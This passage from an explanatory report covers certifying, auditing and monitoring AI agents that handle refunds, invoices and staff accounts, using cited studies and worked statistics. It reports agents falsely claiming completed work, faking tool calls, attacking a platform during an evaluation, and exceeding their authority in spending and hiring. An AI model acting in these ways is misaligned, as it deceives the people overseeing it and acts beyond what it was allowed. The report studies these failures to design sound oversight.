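GLM-5.2 shows why the average isn't enough. Its joint reliability of 76.2 per cent is above the target, but the lower bound of 72.5 per cent is below it. Better reviewers could not make it qualify, because they would see only one case in nine. Working alone, the agent was right on 75.7 per cent of the first half of cases but only about 71 per cent of the second, a difference that could easily be chance. A company that had tested it on the first half alone would have put it into service with far too little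 review. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that it would have qualified with a larger safety margin, which would have sent 32 per cent of cases to people.

They repeated the procedure for 31 different targets, which produced 496 combinations of agent and target. Without a safety margin, 46 per cent qualified on the second half, and with a five-point margin, 95 per cent did. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because an arrangement can qualify by sending every case to a person, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's did. Gemini stated only five different levels of confidence, so the procedure could not find a useful threshold between them.

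Coarse confidence levels also complicate comparisons between agents. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence better predicted its errors, yet Qwen needed almost twice as much review because its nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points. The gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 may also depend partly on where their thresholds fall, so a company should compare agents across several targets.

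Chatrath and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, which did about as well as confidence alone. It sent every "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous" answer to a person and used confidence only for the rest. They had expected this to waste reviewers' time, but it required review of 48.9 per cent of cases on average, against 53 per cent for confidence alone. The answers in those two categories were in fact wrong more often. The refund company might likewise find that reviewing every damage claim works as well as asking the agent how sure it is.

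### How far the READY results carry

The results depend heavily on how often reviewers are assumed to be right. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the reviewers' success rate from 90 to 80 per cent, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53 to 76 per cent. With perfect reviewers, it fell to 39 per cent. The researchers defend using an assumption by stating it openly and calculating the lowest reviewer success rate at which each agent would still qualify. That rate is 68 per cent for Sonnet 5 and 80.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. A company can check whether its own reviewers meet the required rate. If an expert finds 90 of 100 reviewed cases correct, the company can be 95 per cent confident that its reviewers exceed 80.5 per cent, but 36 correct out of 40 would not be enough.

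This check has to use the cases that the agent sends to review, which are probably harder than average. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs written by separate teams for one task. When one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, a clinician may struggle with a record that was difficult for the agent. Chatrath and colleagues recognise that h may change with the threshold, but their main calculation keeps it constant. They also cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

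The definition of success matters as well. In about 22 per cent of runs, the agent made a serious mistake in its procedure, sometimes while reaching the right verdict. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the average review share rose from 53 to 70 per cent, and the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 narrowed to 41.6 against 46.9 per cent. (Their discussion describes both as undeployable under this definition, but their own results show both qualifying.)

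A smaller statistical flaw is that the published calculation treats the share of cases that go to review as fixed, although the method requires the lower bound to allow for chance variation in that share. This makes little difference here because accepted and reviewed cases have fairly similar success rates. It could matter more where people are much better than the agent.

A target of 76 per cent allows almost one wrong audit in four. No company would accept that for refunds, but the assumed reviewers could not support a much stricter target. They are right 90 per cent of the time, and accuracy on the accepted cases is lower, so the joint reliability can't exceed 90 per cent. Even with better reviewers, 375 cases would be a small sample. If the agent handled all of them alone, a single failure would put the lower bound below a target of 99 per cent.

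The study also covers only work that the agent finishes before anyone decides whether to review the result, so the researchers can try many thresholds on the same saved runs. This method would suit refunds if the payment system held each payment until the threshold had been applied. It does not suit an agent that asks a clerk for help halfway through a claim. The clerk's answer changes what the agent does next, so the company would have to rerun the trial for each policy. READY can include a separate limit on severe losses, but the audit study did not use one, so every wrong answer counted the same.

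Scale AI sells evaluation services and would benefit if companies adopted a procedure that needs hundreds of expertly judged cases. The paper reports results that its authors did not expect, including the success of the simpler rule, and it describes the testbed as open, so others can repeat the work. For now, the evidence that READY reduces human review without losing reliability comes from one company and one set of cases, and human reviewers were represented only by a number in the formula.

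A company that adopts such a threshold should still check a random sample of the results it accepts. Otherwise, once the agent is in service, nobody reviews the cases above the threshold, and the company can no longer measure a, the success rate on which most of the calculation depends. The number of cases checked matters more than the percentage. Checking 5 per cent of 400 refunds a day gives 20 cases, so clerks would need 15 days to collect the 299 cases without an error that support a failure rate below 1 per cent. Checking 5 per cent of 40 invoices a day gives two cases, so collecting 299 would take five months.

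## Rotation across operational functions

The household-goods company wants its refund agent to handle supplier invoices and staff accounts too, so it needs evidence of the agent's competence in all three functions. Employers often collect such evidence about people by rotation. A trainee doctor or accountant works for a few months in each department, and a senior colleague assesses them at the end of each posting. The trainee also learns from every posting, so a poor first month with invoices may matter little by the end of the year.

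### Teaching or sampling

An agent learns from rotation only if something carries over from one function to the next. One way to achieve this is for the developer to train the underlying model on the work. In medicine, *ResidencyRL* (2026) trained clinical agents on simulated patient encounters. It reports that they also improved in oncology, a specialty outside the training, according to both human experts and automated scoring. Nobody has yet confirmed the benefit with real patients.

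The other way is a memory, such as a file of notes that the agent writes after each case and reads before the next. Without memory or training, rotation only samples the agent's performance in each function. The order of the functions then makes no difference, and the company can test three copies at the same time, but an agent that performs poorly won't improve with time.

If the agent keeps a memory, processing 500 refunds may make it better or worse at handling invoices. The company can test this by giving the same invoices to two copies of the agent, one with its notes from the refunds and one with an empty memory. *Use and Disuse* (2026) compares memory methods this way, moving agents from simulated household tasks to science experiments and from answering questions to checking claims. Only two methods, Hippocam and ACE, improved results after both moves. The others had mixed, unchanged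 or worse results.

### How memory helps and contaminates

A note from one case can help with a similar one. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an IBM assistant that tried to submit an expense claim before converting the receipt photo to an accepted format. The assistant learned the missing step and applied it to a later task. This is only one example, and both tasks belonged to the same procedure.

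The best evidence on transfer between kinds of work comes from programming. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on each of six benchmarks, giving them notes only from the other five. Notes written as general insights raised the average score of agents using GPT-5-mini from 52.3 to 56.0 per cent. Raw records of earlier commands raised it only to 53.4 per cent, and scores fell on two of the six benchmarks. The useful notes mostly concerned working habits, such as checking a result before submitting it. An agent passed a task if any of three attempts succeeded, so the gain is in capability and may not extend to reliability. Programming tasks also have more languages and tools in common than refund and account-access tasks do.

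An agent that keeps rewriting its general notes can lose the conditions under which a lesson holds. For example, "accept the claim without a delivery note if tracking confirms delivery" might be a sound rule for refunds. If the agent shortened this to "a delivery note is optional", it would pay for goods that never arrived.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured this kind of decay. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 visual puzzles in a set without memory. After ten rounds of rewriting its notes on those same puzzles, with the correct solutions available each time, it solved 52.6 per cent. In another experiment, a coding agent using GPT-5.5 had full control of its memory. Its accuracy was 78 per cent without memory, peaked at 80 per cent with it, and fell to 68 per cent after 400 steps. Notes decayed faster when the agent updated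 them from a mixture of task types than from one type at a time, so an agent that switches between refunds and invoices all day may be at greater risk. Keeping the original case records worked about as well as most methods of distilling them into lessons. The tasks were mainly puzzles and simulations, so notes may decay at a different speed in an office.

Even an accurate memory can mislead an agent if the next tool works differently. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had six models complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail program, then changed one detail of the program without announcing it. In some cases, priority 1 changed from "most urgent" to "least urgent". When the documentation didn't explain the values, agents without experience succeeded in 63 per cent of tasks, those with up-to-date experience in all of them, and those with outdated experience in 23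 per cent. Complete documentation did not solve the problem, because experienced agents rarely consulted it. In 347 of 348 failed runs, they told the user that the task was done.

Xu and colleagues changed a single program and did not move agents between departments. But two departments' tools can easily use the same field in opposite ways, and an agent moved from one to the other would have the same reason to repeat what had worked before. Having the agent read the record back after each change prevented the failures but more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

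Notes can also be wrong from the start. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) examines a system in which an automatic judge marked some failed tasks as successes, so the agent later received lessons from those tasks as good advice. Memory creates a privacy problem too. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that mentions one customer's incident while helping another. An agent that had just closed a departing employee's account might similarly reveal the departure to a colleague asking for a new password.

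*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) uses the term "cross-family interference" for cases where a lesson from one family of tasks harms performance on another, and proposes controlling which tasks can retrieve each lesson. The simplest version is a separate memory for each function, but this gives up any benefit from sharing lessons between functions. If the company wants a shared memory, it should save a copy before the tests and certify the agent with exactly that copy.

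### Does success in one function predict success in another?

*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of office functions. It simulates a company with 75 employees and contains 420 tasks, each confined to administration, finance, human resources, information technology, legal affairs, procurement or project work. To pass, an agent had to produce the right outcome for the user and leave the database in the right state. Each of the 124 configurations tested combined a model, a harness (the software that runs the model as an agent) and one of two ways of presenting the tools. The median configuration passed 67.9 per cent of tasks, and the best passed 76.4 per cent.

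Averaged across configurations, agents passed 80.7 per cent of the human resources tasks and 51.6 per cent of the project tasks. Some functions had a larger share of the hardest tasks, but this could explain only about four points of the 29-point gap, judging by the median scores at each difficulty level. The functions ranked in much the same order whichever harness ran the model. A company could therefore use one agent's results to guess where the next agent will struggle, and plan more test cases there. The results don't show how well an individual agent's score in finance predicts its score in procurement. They also come from one simulated company, with requests in Chinese and a single run per configuration.

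Customer service offers a comparison of individual models. τ²-bench simulates conversations with customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, and the agent passes if the database ends in exactly the right state. The retail tasks include returns and refunds. *MAD-OPD* (2026) notes that the latest release corrects more than 75 airline and retail tasks, so older scores in those two areas are not directly comparable with new ones. *XYEval* (2026) reports results for five models, first on the ordinary tasks and then with misleading suggestions added:

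| Model | Airline, ordinary / misled | Retail, ordinary / misled | Telecoms, ordinary / misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.0 / 64.0 | 88.6 / 79.0 | 93.0 / 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0 / 44.0 | 85.1 / 58.8 | 97.4 / 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84.0 / 42.0 | 80.7 / 53.5 | 92.1 / 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.0 / 42.0 | 87.7 / 66.7 | 96.5 / 93.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.0 / 52.0 | 89.5 / 78.1 | 87.7 / 76.3 |

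On the ordinary tasks, GPT-5.5 had the best retail score and shared the best airline score, but came last in telecoms. The effect of bad advice also varied by function. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 48 points in the airline tasks and 3.5 in telecoms, although its ordinary scores in the two functions were 6.5 points apart. Five models are too few to estimate a correlation, but a company that chose GPT-5.5 based on retail scores would have picked the weakest of the five for telecoms.

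The scoring method can make an agent's scores differ between functions for reasons that have little to do with its judgement. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 516 support tasks in five businesses, which marks a correct decision as a failure if the agent records it with nonstandard values. A function with stricter forms would look harder even if its decisions were easier. Benchmarks can also cover functions unevenly. TheAgentCompany, a simulation of a software firm, covers finance only superficially, according to *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), so a good overall score there is weak evidence that an agent can handle invoices.

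Adding functions can also make an agent worse at the one it already has. On 150 of their tasks, Liu and colleagues gave agents the tools for all seven functions, although each task needed the tools for only one. This raised the number of tools from 158 to 898. Success fell by 5.1 percentage points when the agent received every tool description at the start, and by 3.1 points when it could search for tools as needed. A refund agent that passed with only the refund tools should therefore repeat at least part of its test after it receives the invoice tools.

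### What an average hides

An average across functions can hide weak performance in one of them, just as an overall checklist score can hide a failed critical item. An agent that succeeds on 99 per cent of cases in four functions and 80 per cent in a fifth still averages 95.2 per cent.

Weighting the average by the number of cases can hide the problem further. If the agent handles 400 refunds a day with 99 per cent success and 40 invoices with 80 per cent, its overall success rate is 97.3 per cent. But it makes four mistakes with refunds and eight with invoices, and each invoice mistake costs more. Setting a separate requirement for each function avoids this, as does Weber and Taneja's rule that an agent earns its authority one skill at a time.

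### Handoffs between functions

Some work passes through several functions. To pay a new supplier, an agent might open the supplier's record, match the first invoice to an order and release the money. If each step succeeds 97 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all three succeed in 91.3 per cent of cases (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97).

Errors may not be independent. The whole chain could succeed in as many as 97 per cent of cases if the same awkward suppliers cause all the errors, but it succeeds in only 91 per cent if no supplier causes more than one. The success rate for independent errors is already close to 91 per cent, so dependence between errors can lower it only slightly.

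The greater danger is that the 97 per cent doesn't hold inside the chain. The company probably tested the matching step on supplier records that clerks had prepared. The agent's records may be correct but leave out a detail that clerks always include, which may make the matching step fail more often. But a later step can catch an earlier mistake, which would raise the success rate.

Testing the whole chain answers these questions and takes fewer cases. For three independent steps to all succeed 99 per cent of the time, each must succeed about 99.67 per cent of the time. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence takes 895 failure-free cases for each step, while showing 99 per cent success for the full chain at the same confidence takes 299 failure-free runs.

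### Certifying five functions together

If an agent handles 299 test cases without a failure, the zero-failure formula gives 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. A company with five functions might run this test in each and authorise the agent wherever it passes. But an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 per cent in every function has about a 5 per cent chance of passing each test by luck. If the results are independent, its chance of wrongly passing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

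To keep that risk below 5 per cent overall, the company can allow a 1 per cent risk in each function, which means testing each with 99 per cent confidence:

n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.99) = 458.2, rounded up to 459

With a 1 per cent risk on each of the five tests, the combined risk is at most 5 per cent, even if the results are not independent. The tests then need 2,295 clean cases in total instead of 1,495.

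The stricter test is unnecessary if the company will authorise all five functions or none. An agent unfit for one function must still pass that function's test, and with 299 cases it has at most a 5 per cent chance of doing so. However, good agents will often fail. An agent that fails one case in 1,000 in every function has a 22 per cent chance of completing all five 299-case tests without an error. With 459 cases per function, the chance is 10 per cent. A longer test that permits a few failures would be less likely to reject such an agent.

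The function that comes up least often usually determines how long certification takes. At 400 refunds a day, the company collects 459 cases in less than two days, but at three account requests a day, it needs 153 days. The software supplier may well replace the model in that time.

### When results can be pooled

Pooled test results do not establish an agent's failure rate in any single function. A company short of time might combine 60 clean cases from each of five functions into 300, enough to support an overall failure rate below 1 per cent if real work has the same mix. But an agent that fails on 4 per cent of invoices and nothing else has an average failure rate of 0.8 per cent across five equally busy functions. It meets the overall limit, while its failure rate on invoices is four times that limit. On their own, 60 clean invoices support only an upper bound of 4.9 per cent.

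Applying the pooled figure to each function assumes that the agent fails equally often in all of them. The gap between human resources and project work in the OfficePrism results makes this a poor starting assumption. A clean record doesn't support it either, because the company has no failures to compare across functions.

Pooling test results is easier to justify when the functions share a step. For both refunds and invoices, the agent must check the ledger if the payment system stops responding. If the agent has the same tool and instructions and receives the same information in both cases, 30 clean recoveries from each function can count as 60. The upper bound on the rate of double payments then falls from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. If the invoice system shows a different error message, the company should keep the counts separate.

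Partial pooling, as statisticians call it, is a middle course in which results from one function count towards another to the extent that the two have behaved alike. With only three functions and few failures, it is hard to estimate from the data how alike they are, so the answer depends heavily on what the company assumed beforehand.

### One agent running a shop

Testing functions separately cannot show what happens when an agent has to balance them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI in real businesses, have tested agents on several functions at once by having them run small shops. In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius sold snacks and other goods in the company's offices in San Francisco, New York and London. It researched suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. It had no access to a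 payment interface, so a person had to check each purchase.

In the first phase, Claudius lost money by giving discounts and free goods, so Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But the chief executive also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. A test that measured only discounts would have shown a large improvement without counting the money lost through refunds.

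Other failures began with requests that a shopkeeping test would probably not include. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to do so, and the pay was well below California's minimum wage. Both agents were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, until a staff member pointed out that US law bans such contracts.

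The business improved, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic credits better tools and a requirement to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A separate agent for custom merchandise also did well, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because the two agents had clearly different roles. The models, tools and instructions all changed during the trial, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

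*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the machine led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. For one of them, Andon Market in San Francisco, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop with two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but also made scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders.

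bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle and initially scheduled too few people for the weekend rush. The shop had lost about 13,000 dollars by then. It was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays a visit by SFGate. New shops often lose money, and this one pays 7,500 dollars a month in rent, so the losses alone are weak evidence about Luna's competence. Andon Labs remained the legal employer and handled personnel matters such as pay for cancelled shifts, so Luna did not run every function alone.

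Luna's most telling failure concerned an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote the attendance policy, forgot it, and dismissed the employee only after someone reminded it of the rules. Luna might have passed one test on writing policies and another on applying a policy it was given, but it failed to remember, weeks later, that the policy existed.

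### When one agent approves and pays

Companies normally have one person approve an invoice and another release the money, so that a fraud or mistake has to get past both. An agent that performs several functions can remove this protection without breaking the rules of any of them. At Andon Market, the same agent judged whether the shop needed more candles and held the card that paid for them.

The household-goods company has a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose a fraudster poses as a new purchasing clerk and asks the agent for an account. The agent finds a convincing confirmation and opens the account. The fraudster uses it to change a supplier's bank details, and a week later the agent pays a genuine invoice to the address on file. This payment would pass the invoice test because the amount, order and bank details match the records. To expose the weakness, the company needs a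 test case that begins with the account request and ends with the payment.

Giving the two duties to two agents helps only if they make different mistakes. If each independently misses one forged invoice in ten, both miss one in 100, but if they run on the same model and miss the same forgeries, both still miss one in ten. Anthropic found that its chief executive agent shared many of Claudius's blind spots, and attributes this to their having the same underlying model. A person, or a block in the payment system, is a safer second check. For example, the company could stop payments to any supplier whose bank details changed within the past 30 days until someone has telephoned that supplier.

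### Reliability profiles for financial services

A single grade can't describe an agent that is ready to pay refunds but not to open accounts. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a structured profile instead. The working draft dates from September 2026 and comes with the support of MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Each profile covers one agent as a particular institution has set it up, and claims that the agent works reliably within limits on four axes:

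- The autonomy tier runs from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval at the time and software blocks anything outside its limits.
- The operational design domain is the setting, including the use case, data, customers and country. The draft lists 52 possible use cases, from mortgage applications to insurance claims.
- The action classes state what the agent may and may not do. There are twelve, ordered roughly by how hard an action is to undo, from reading records to changing access rights and creating further agents.
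- The control envelope lists the safeguards around the agent, such as spending caps, restricted credentials and human approval.

The company's three functions might have these entries, which are illustrations:

| | Refunds | Supplier invoices | Staff accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | T4: pays up to 200 euros alone | T2: a person approves each payment | T3: handles routine requests and asks about doubtful ones |
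| Permitted | Write to customers; refund the original card | Match invoices; draft payments | Reset passwords; open standard accounts |
| Prohibited | Change bank details | Release payments; change bank details | Grant payment rights; raise the refund limit |
| Floor | Pays no false claimant in the test | Drafts no payment for a forged invoice | Gives no access to an impostor |
| Evidence | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 1 |

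A floor works like a critical item on the refund checklist. If the agent fails one, the institution cannot issue the profile. The results are not combined into an overall score. They include success and consistency across repeated runs, attempts at prohibited actions, and how well the agent recognises cases outside its domain.

The evidence levels describe who has checked the claim. At Level 1, the institution compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the institution runs its own tests on the agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests. Each axis has its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four. If an assessor has tested the permitted actions but the institution has only described its safeguards, the headline is Level 1. The same rule would suit an institution that reports on several functions, because its worst result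 would be visible at once.

The profile guards against some of the failures in the shop experiments. Moving the agent into a new domain ordinarily voids the profile, so a refund profile can't gradually become permission to pay invoices. For systems of several agents, the institution must also record what the agents can do together, such as when one prepares a transaction and another submits it. The company should do the same for a single agent with three functions, because permissions to open accounts and pay invoices can look harmless when listed separately but be risky in combination.

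An agent's autonomy depends on how people supervise it in practice. If clerks approve every invoice payment without reading it, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3 even though its settings require approval. An assessor can't determine this from a laboratory test and needs the company's approval records.

Like the World Economic Forum's profile, the draft lets each institution set its own pass marks. A separate label for agents tested in a shared environment is meant to allow comparisons, but Hsu and colleagues expect that environment to be among the hardest and most expensive parts to build. They also acknowledge that institutions have an incentive to classify their agents favourably, and that Levels 1 and 2 rely on self-assessment.

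The profiles are still a proposal and have not yet been piloted. The first planned trial will test whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. Later research would examine whether agents with good profiles have fewer incidents in service.

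## Periodic reports and renewal of the certificate

A certificate or reliability profile describes an agent at the time it was tested. Afterwards, the supplier may update the model, customers may bring different claims, and the clerks who check the agent's work may lose interest. The household-goods company will notice such changes only if somebody regularly counts what the agent does and compares the results with earlier ones, as Doctronic must do in its monthly reports to Utah. The company also needs rules for when a bad result or a change to the agent ends the certificate.

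### What a report should contain

The table shows an illustrative monthly report on refunds. The agent receives 12,000 claims, settles 11,040 alone and escalates the rest. A clerk checks a random sample of 430 settled claims.

| Entry | Example | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases and their mix | 11,400 ordinary returns, 600 damage claims | Some kinds of claim are harder than others |
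| Errors by severity | In the sample, 7 sums wrong by under 5 euros, 2 valid claims refused, no false claimant paid | One payment to a fraudster may matter more than all nine |
| Escalations | 960 claims, of which clerks found 300 needless | Too many waste staff time, and too few may mean the agent is guessing |
| Reviewer overrides | Clerks reversed 14 decisions | Each one is an error that somebody caught |
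| Near misses | The payment system blocked 6 refunds above 200 euros | The company lost nothing, but the agent tried to exceed its authority |
| Version changes | New model on the 12th, edited returns policy on the 20th | Results from before and after describe different agents |
| Cases left unchecked | 10,610 claims | Any errors here are still undiscovered |

During supervised practice, clerks see every proposal, so the last row is zero and the overrides are the most informative entry. Once the agent has operational authority, most of its errors will be in cases nobody checks. Nine errors in 430 checked claims suggest about 230 errors among all the claims the agent settled, but the sample is also compatible with about 400 errors.

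Totals can mislead when the mix of cases changes. Suppose clerks still check every claim, and many parcels arrive broken in the first month but few in the second:

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns | 90 errors in 9,000 (1 per cent) | 171 errors in 11,400 (1.5 per cent) |
| Damage claims | 240 errors in 3,000 (8 per cent) | 60 errors in 600 (10 per cent) |
| All claims | 330 errors in 12,000 (2.8 per cent) | 231 errors in 12,000 (1.9 per cent) |

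The number of errors fell by 30 per cent, although the agent's error rate rose for both kinds of claim. At the second month's error rates, the first month's mix of claims would have produced 435 errors. A report should therefore give an error rate for each kind of claim, plus a total recalculated for a fixed mix. A random sample of 430 claims from the second month would contain only about 20 damage claims, too few for a useful rate, so clerks should check extra damage claims and count them separately.

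### The agent's account, the ledger and the reviewer

Suppose the agent refunds 84 euros for a broken lamp. It might report that it examined the photograph, found the damage and paid the customer. A reviewer can confirm from the payment ledger that 84 euros went to the original card at 14:02, but the ledger contains nothing about the lamp. If the reviewer opens the photograph, it may show a different lamp.

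For the periodic report, the company can count payments, blocked attempts and escalations from its tool records, but it needs an independent reviewer to judge whether the decisions were right. The agent's account can help the reviewer find the reason for a decision, but it is a poor source for the number of correct decisions because agents often claim work they have not done.

### How often agents misreport their work

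The evidence closest to refunds comes from simulated customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 conversations from the public τ²-bench results, covering eight families of models. In one pattern, an airline agent tells a customer it has refunded 686 dollars, but the database contains no such refund. Agents claimed success in 45 per cent of failed airline conversations and 47 per cent of failed retail conversations, which is roughly one in ten of all conversations in each area.

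Advani identified these cases from the wording of the agent's last message and a wrong final state in the database, so the count could include agents that issued a refund for the wrong sum. In the telecoms tasks, only 3 per cent of failures involved a false claim of success. The simulated customer in those tasks could check the state of the system independently, which may have discouraged false claims, but Advani wants more such environments before concluding that this was the cause.

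An agent that writes its own monthly report has to read and summarise many case files. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested similar work. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service, and to state how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within the models' working memory. The researchers then compared each final answer with the record of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen one distinctive line of it.

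In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention the gap. The combined share of these two groups ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models in the same family did not report incomplete work more honestly.

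The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of these defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the scenarios demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The percentages may therefore be higher than in ordinary office work, although reviewing a month of refund files is also long and repetitive.

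Reports from real work contain similar errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that coding agents had given to developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 per cent). In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted after users objected, 69 per cent overstated success. In one case, an agent reported repairing a database, but its code was discarding every instruction meant to create the tables. The developer discovered this only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. On average, users sent 4.3 further messages to deal with a disputed claim.

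*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, found 679 cases (10.3 per cent) in which an agent misreported its own actions. The percentage is a share of reported failures, not of all tasks, so it can't be compared with the 37 per cent.

An agent can misreport without intending to deceive. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) suggests that training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and that agents are often told of a tool failure only in a short message that is easy to overlook. To test the effect of such messages, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave an agent 688 questions that it could answer only with a tool, and made every tool call fail. When the tool reported an error, the agent always admitted that it had no answer. When the tool reported success but returned a blacked-out value, 45 per cent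 of the answers were dishonest, either stating a value or inventing a reason for withholding it.

Across all kinds of failure, the dishonest share fell from 14.1 per cent to 0.87 per cent when the agent first had to state whether the retrieval had worked. The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model, so the rates may differ for current models. The remedy takes little effort, though, and the refund company could require the same statement after every ledger query. It should also make the payment system return an explicit error whenever a refund fails.

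These results also show that a tool log can mark a failed query "ok". An agent may even tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR investigation of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. The company should therefore count refunds from the payment provider's ledger, which the agent cannot edit, rather than from a transcript the agent helps write.

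A second AI model is an uncertain substitute for a human reviewer. Advani tested five models, with several different instructions, on identifying false claims of success. Given one false claim and one true one, the best combination of model and instructions would rank them correctly at most 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models tended to believe confident closing messages. Yang and colleagues had better results with a detector built on the newer GPT-6 Astra, which compares each claim in a report with the records of the work. It scored 93 per cent on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight, about 13 points more than the same model scored when asked a simple question.

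The tasks differ as well as the models. Yang and colleagues' detector had to decide whether the records supported a report, while Advani's judges had to decide whether the customer's request had the right outcome. A company might therefore use a model to compare the agent's statements with the ledger, and have people judge whether a sample of refunds was justified.

### An alarm at six errors

Once clerks check only a sample, the company needs a rule for how many errors should trigger action. Suppose they check 100 randomly chosen refunds each week and raise an alarm at six or more errors. If the agent's true error rate is p, the weekly chance of an alarm is one minus the chance of finding zero to five errors:

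P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(100 − k), for k from 0 to 5

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k refunds out of 100. At the 2 per cent error rate the company accepts in this example, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.5 per cent a week. Over a year, at least one false alarm is still slightly more likely than not.

If the rate rises to 6 per cent, the weekly chance of an alarm is about 56 per cent. The company has a 44 per cent chance of missing the change in the first week, and a 19 per cent chance of missing it for two weeks running. At 400 refunds a day, the agent makes 112 more errors each week than it did before. The table gives the average delay and the extra errors by the time of the alarm, assuming the change happens at the start of a week:

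| New error rate | Weekly chance of an alarm | Average weeks until the alarm | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 8 per cent | 12.4 | 350 |
| 4 per cent | 21 per cent | 4.7 | 260 |
| 6 per cent | 56 per cent | 1.8 | 200 |
| 10 per cent | 94 per cent | 1.1 | 240 |

A rise to 3 per cent does more damage than a rise to 6 per cent, because it goes unnoticed for almost three months. Lowering the alarm to five errors would raise the weekly chance of detecting a 6 per cent rate to 72 per cent, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, or one false alarm every 20 weeks. Checking 200 refunds with an alarm at nine errors would detect the 6 per cent rate 85 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but it would double the clerks' work.

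These figures assume that the clerks notice every error. If they catch only 70 per cent, a true error rate of 6 per cent looks like 4.2 per cent, and the weekly chance of an alarm drops from 56 to 24 per cent. The company therefore needs to keep testing its reviewers with planted errors after the practice period ends.

Six errors would be far too many if they were payments to fraudsters. The company could suspend the agent's authority after a single confirmed payment to a false claimant, and investigate every attempt to exceed the 200-euro limit on the day it happens. The payment system records these attempts, so the company doesn't have to wait for the weekly sample. Clerks can check every staff account request, since there are only three a day.

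The response to an alarm should limit the damage before anyone knows the cause. *Suspension* takes away the agent's authority until someone has examined the problem. An agent that handles refunds can return to the approval stage. If another sample shows that the alarm was false, the company has lost some of its clerks' time. If the error rate has risen, the agent must requalify.

### What ends a certificate

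A certificate can lapse even if every report has been good, usually because the agent has been given a new model, tool, data source, group of users or set of instructions. A new group of users is easy to overlook because the software stays the same. If the company opens its shop to customers in another country, the agent will face different consumer laws and perhaps different kinds of fraud.

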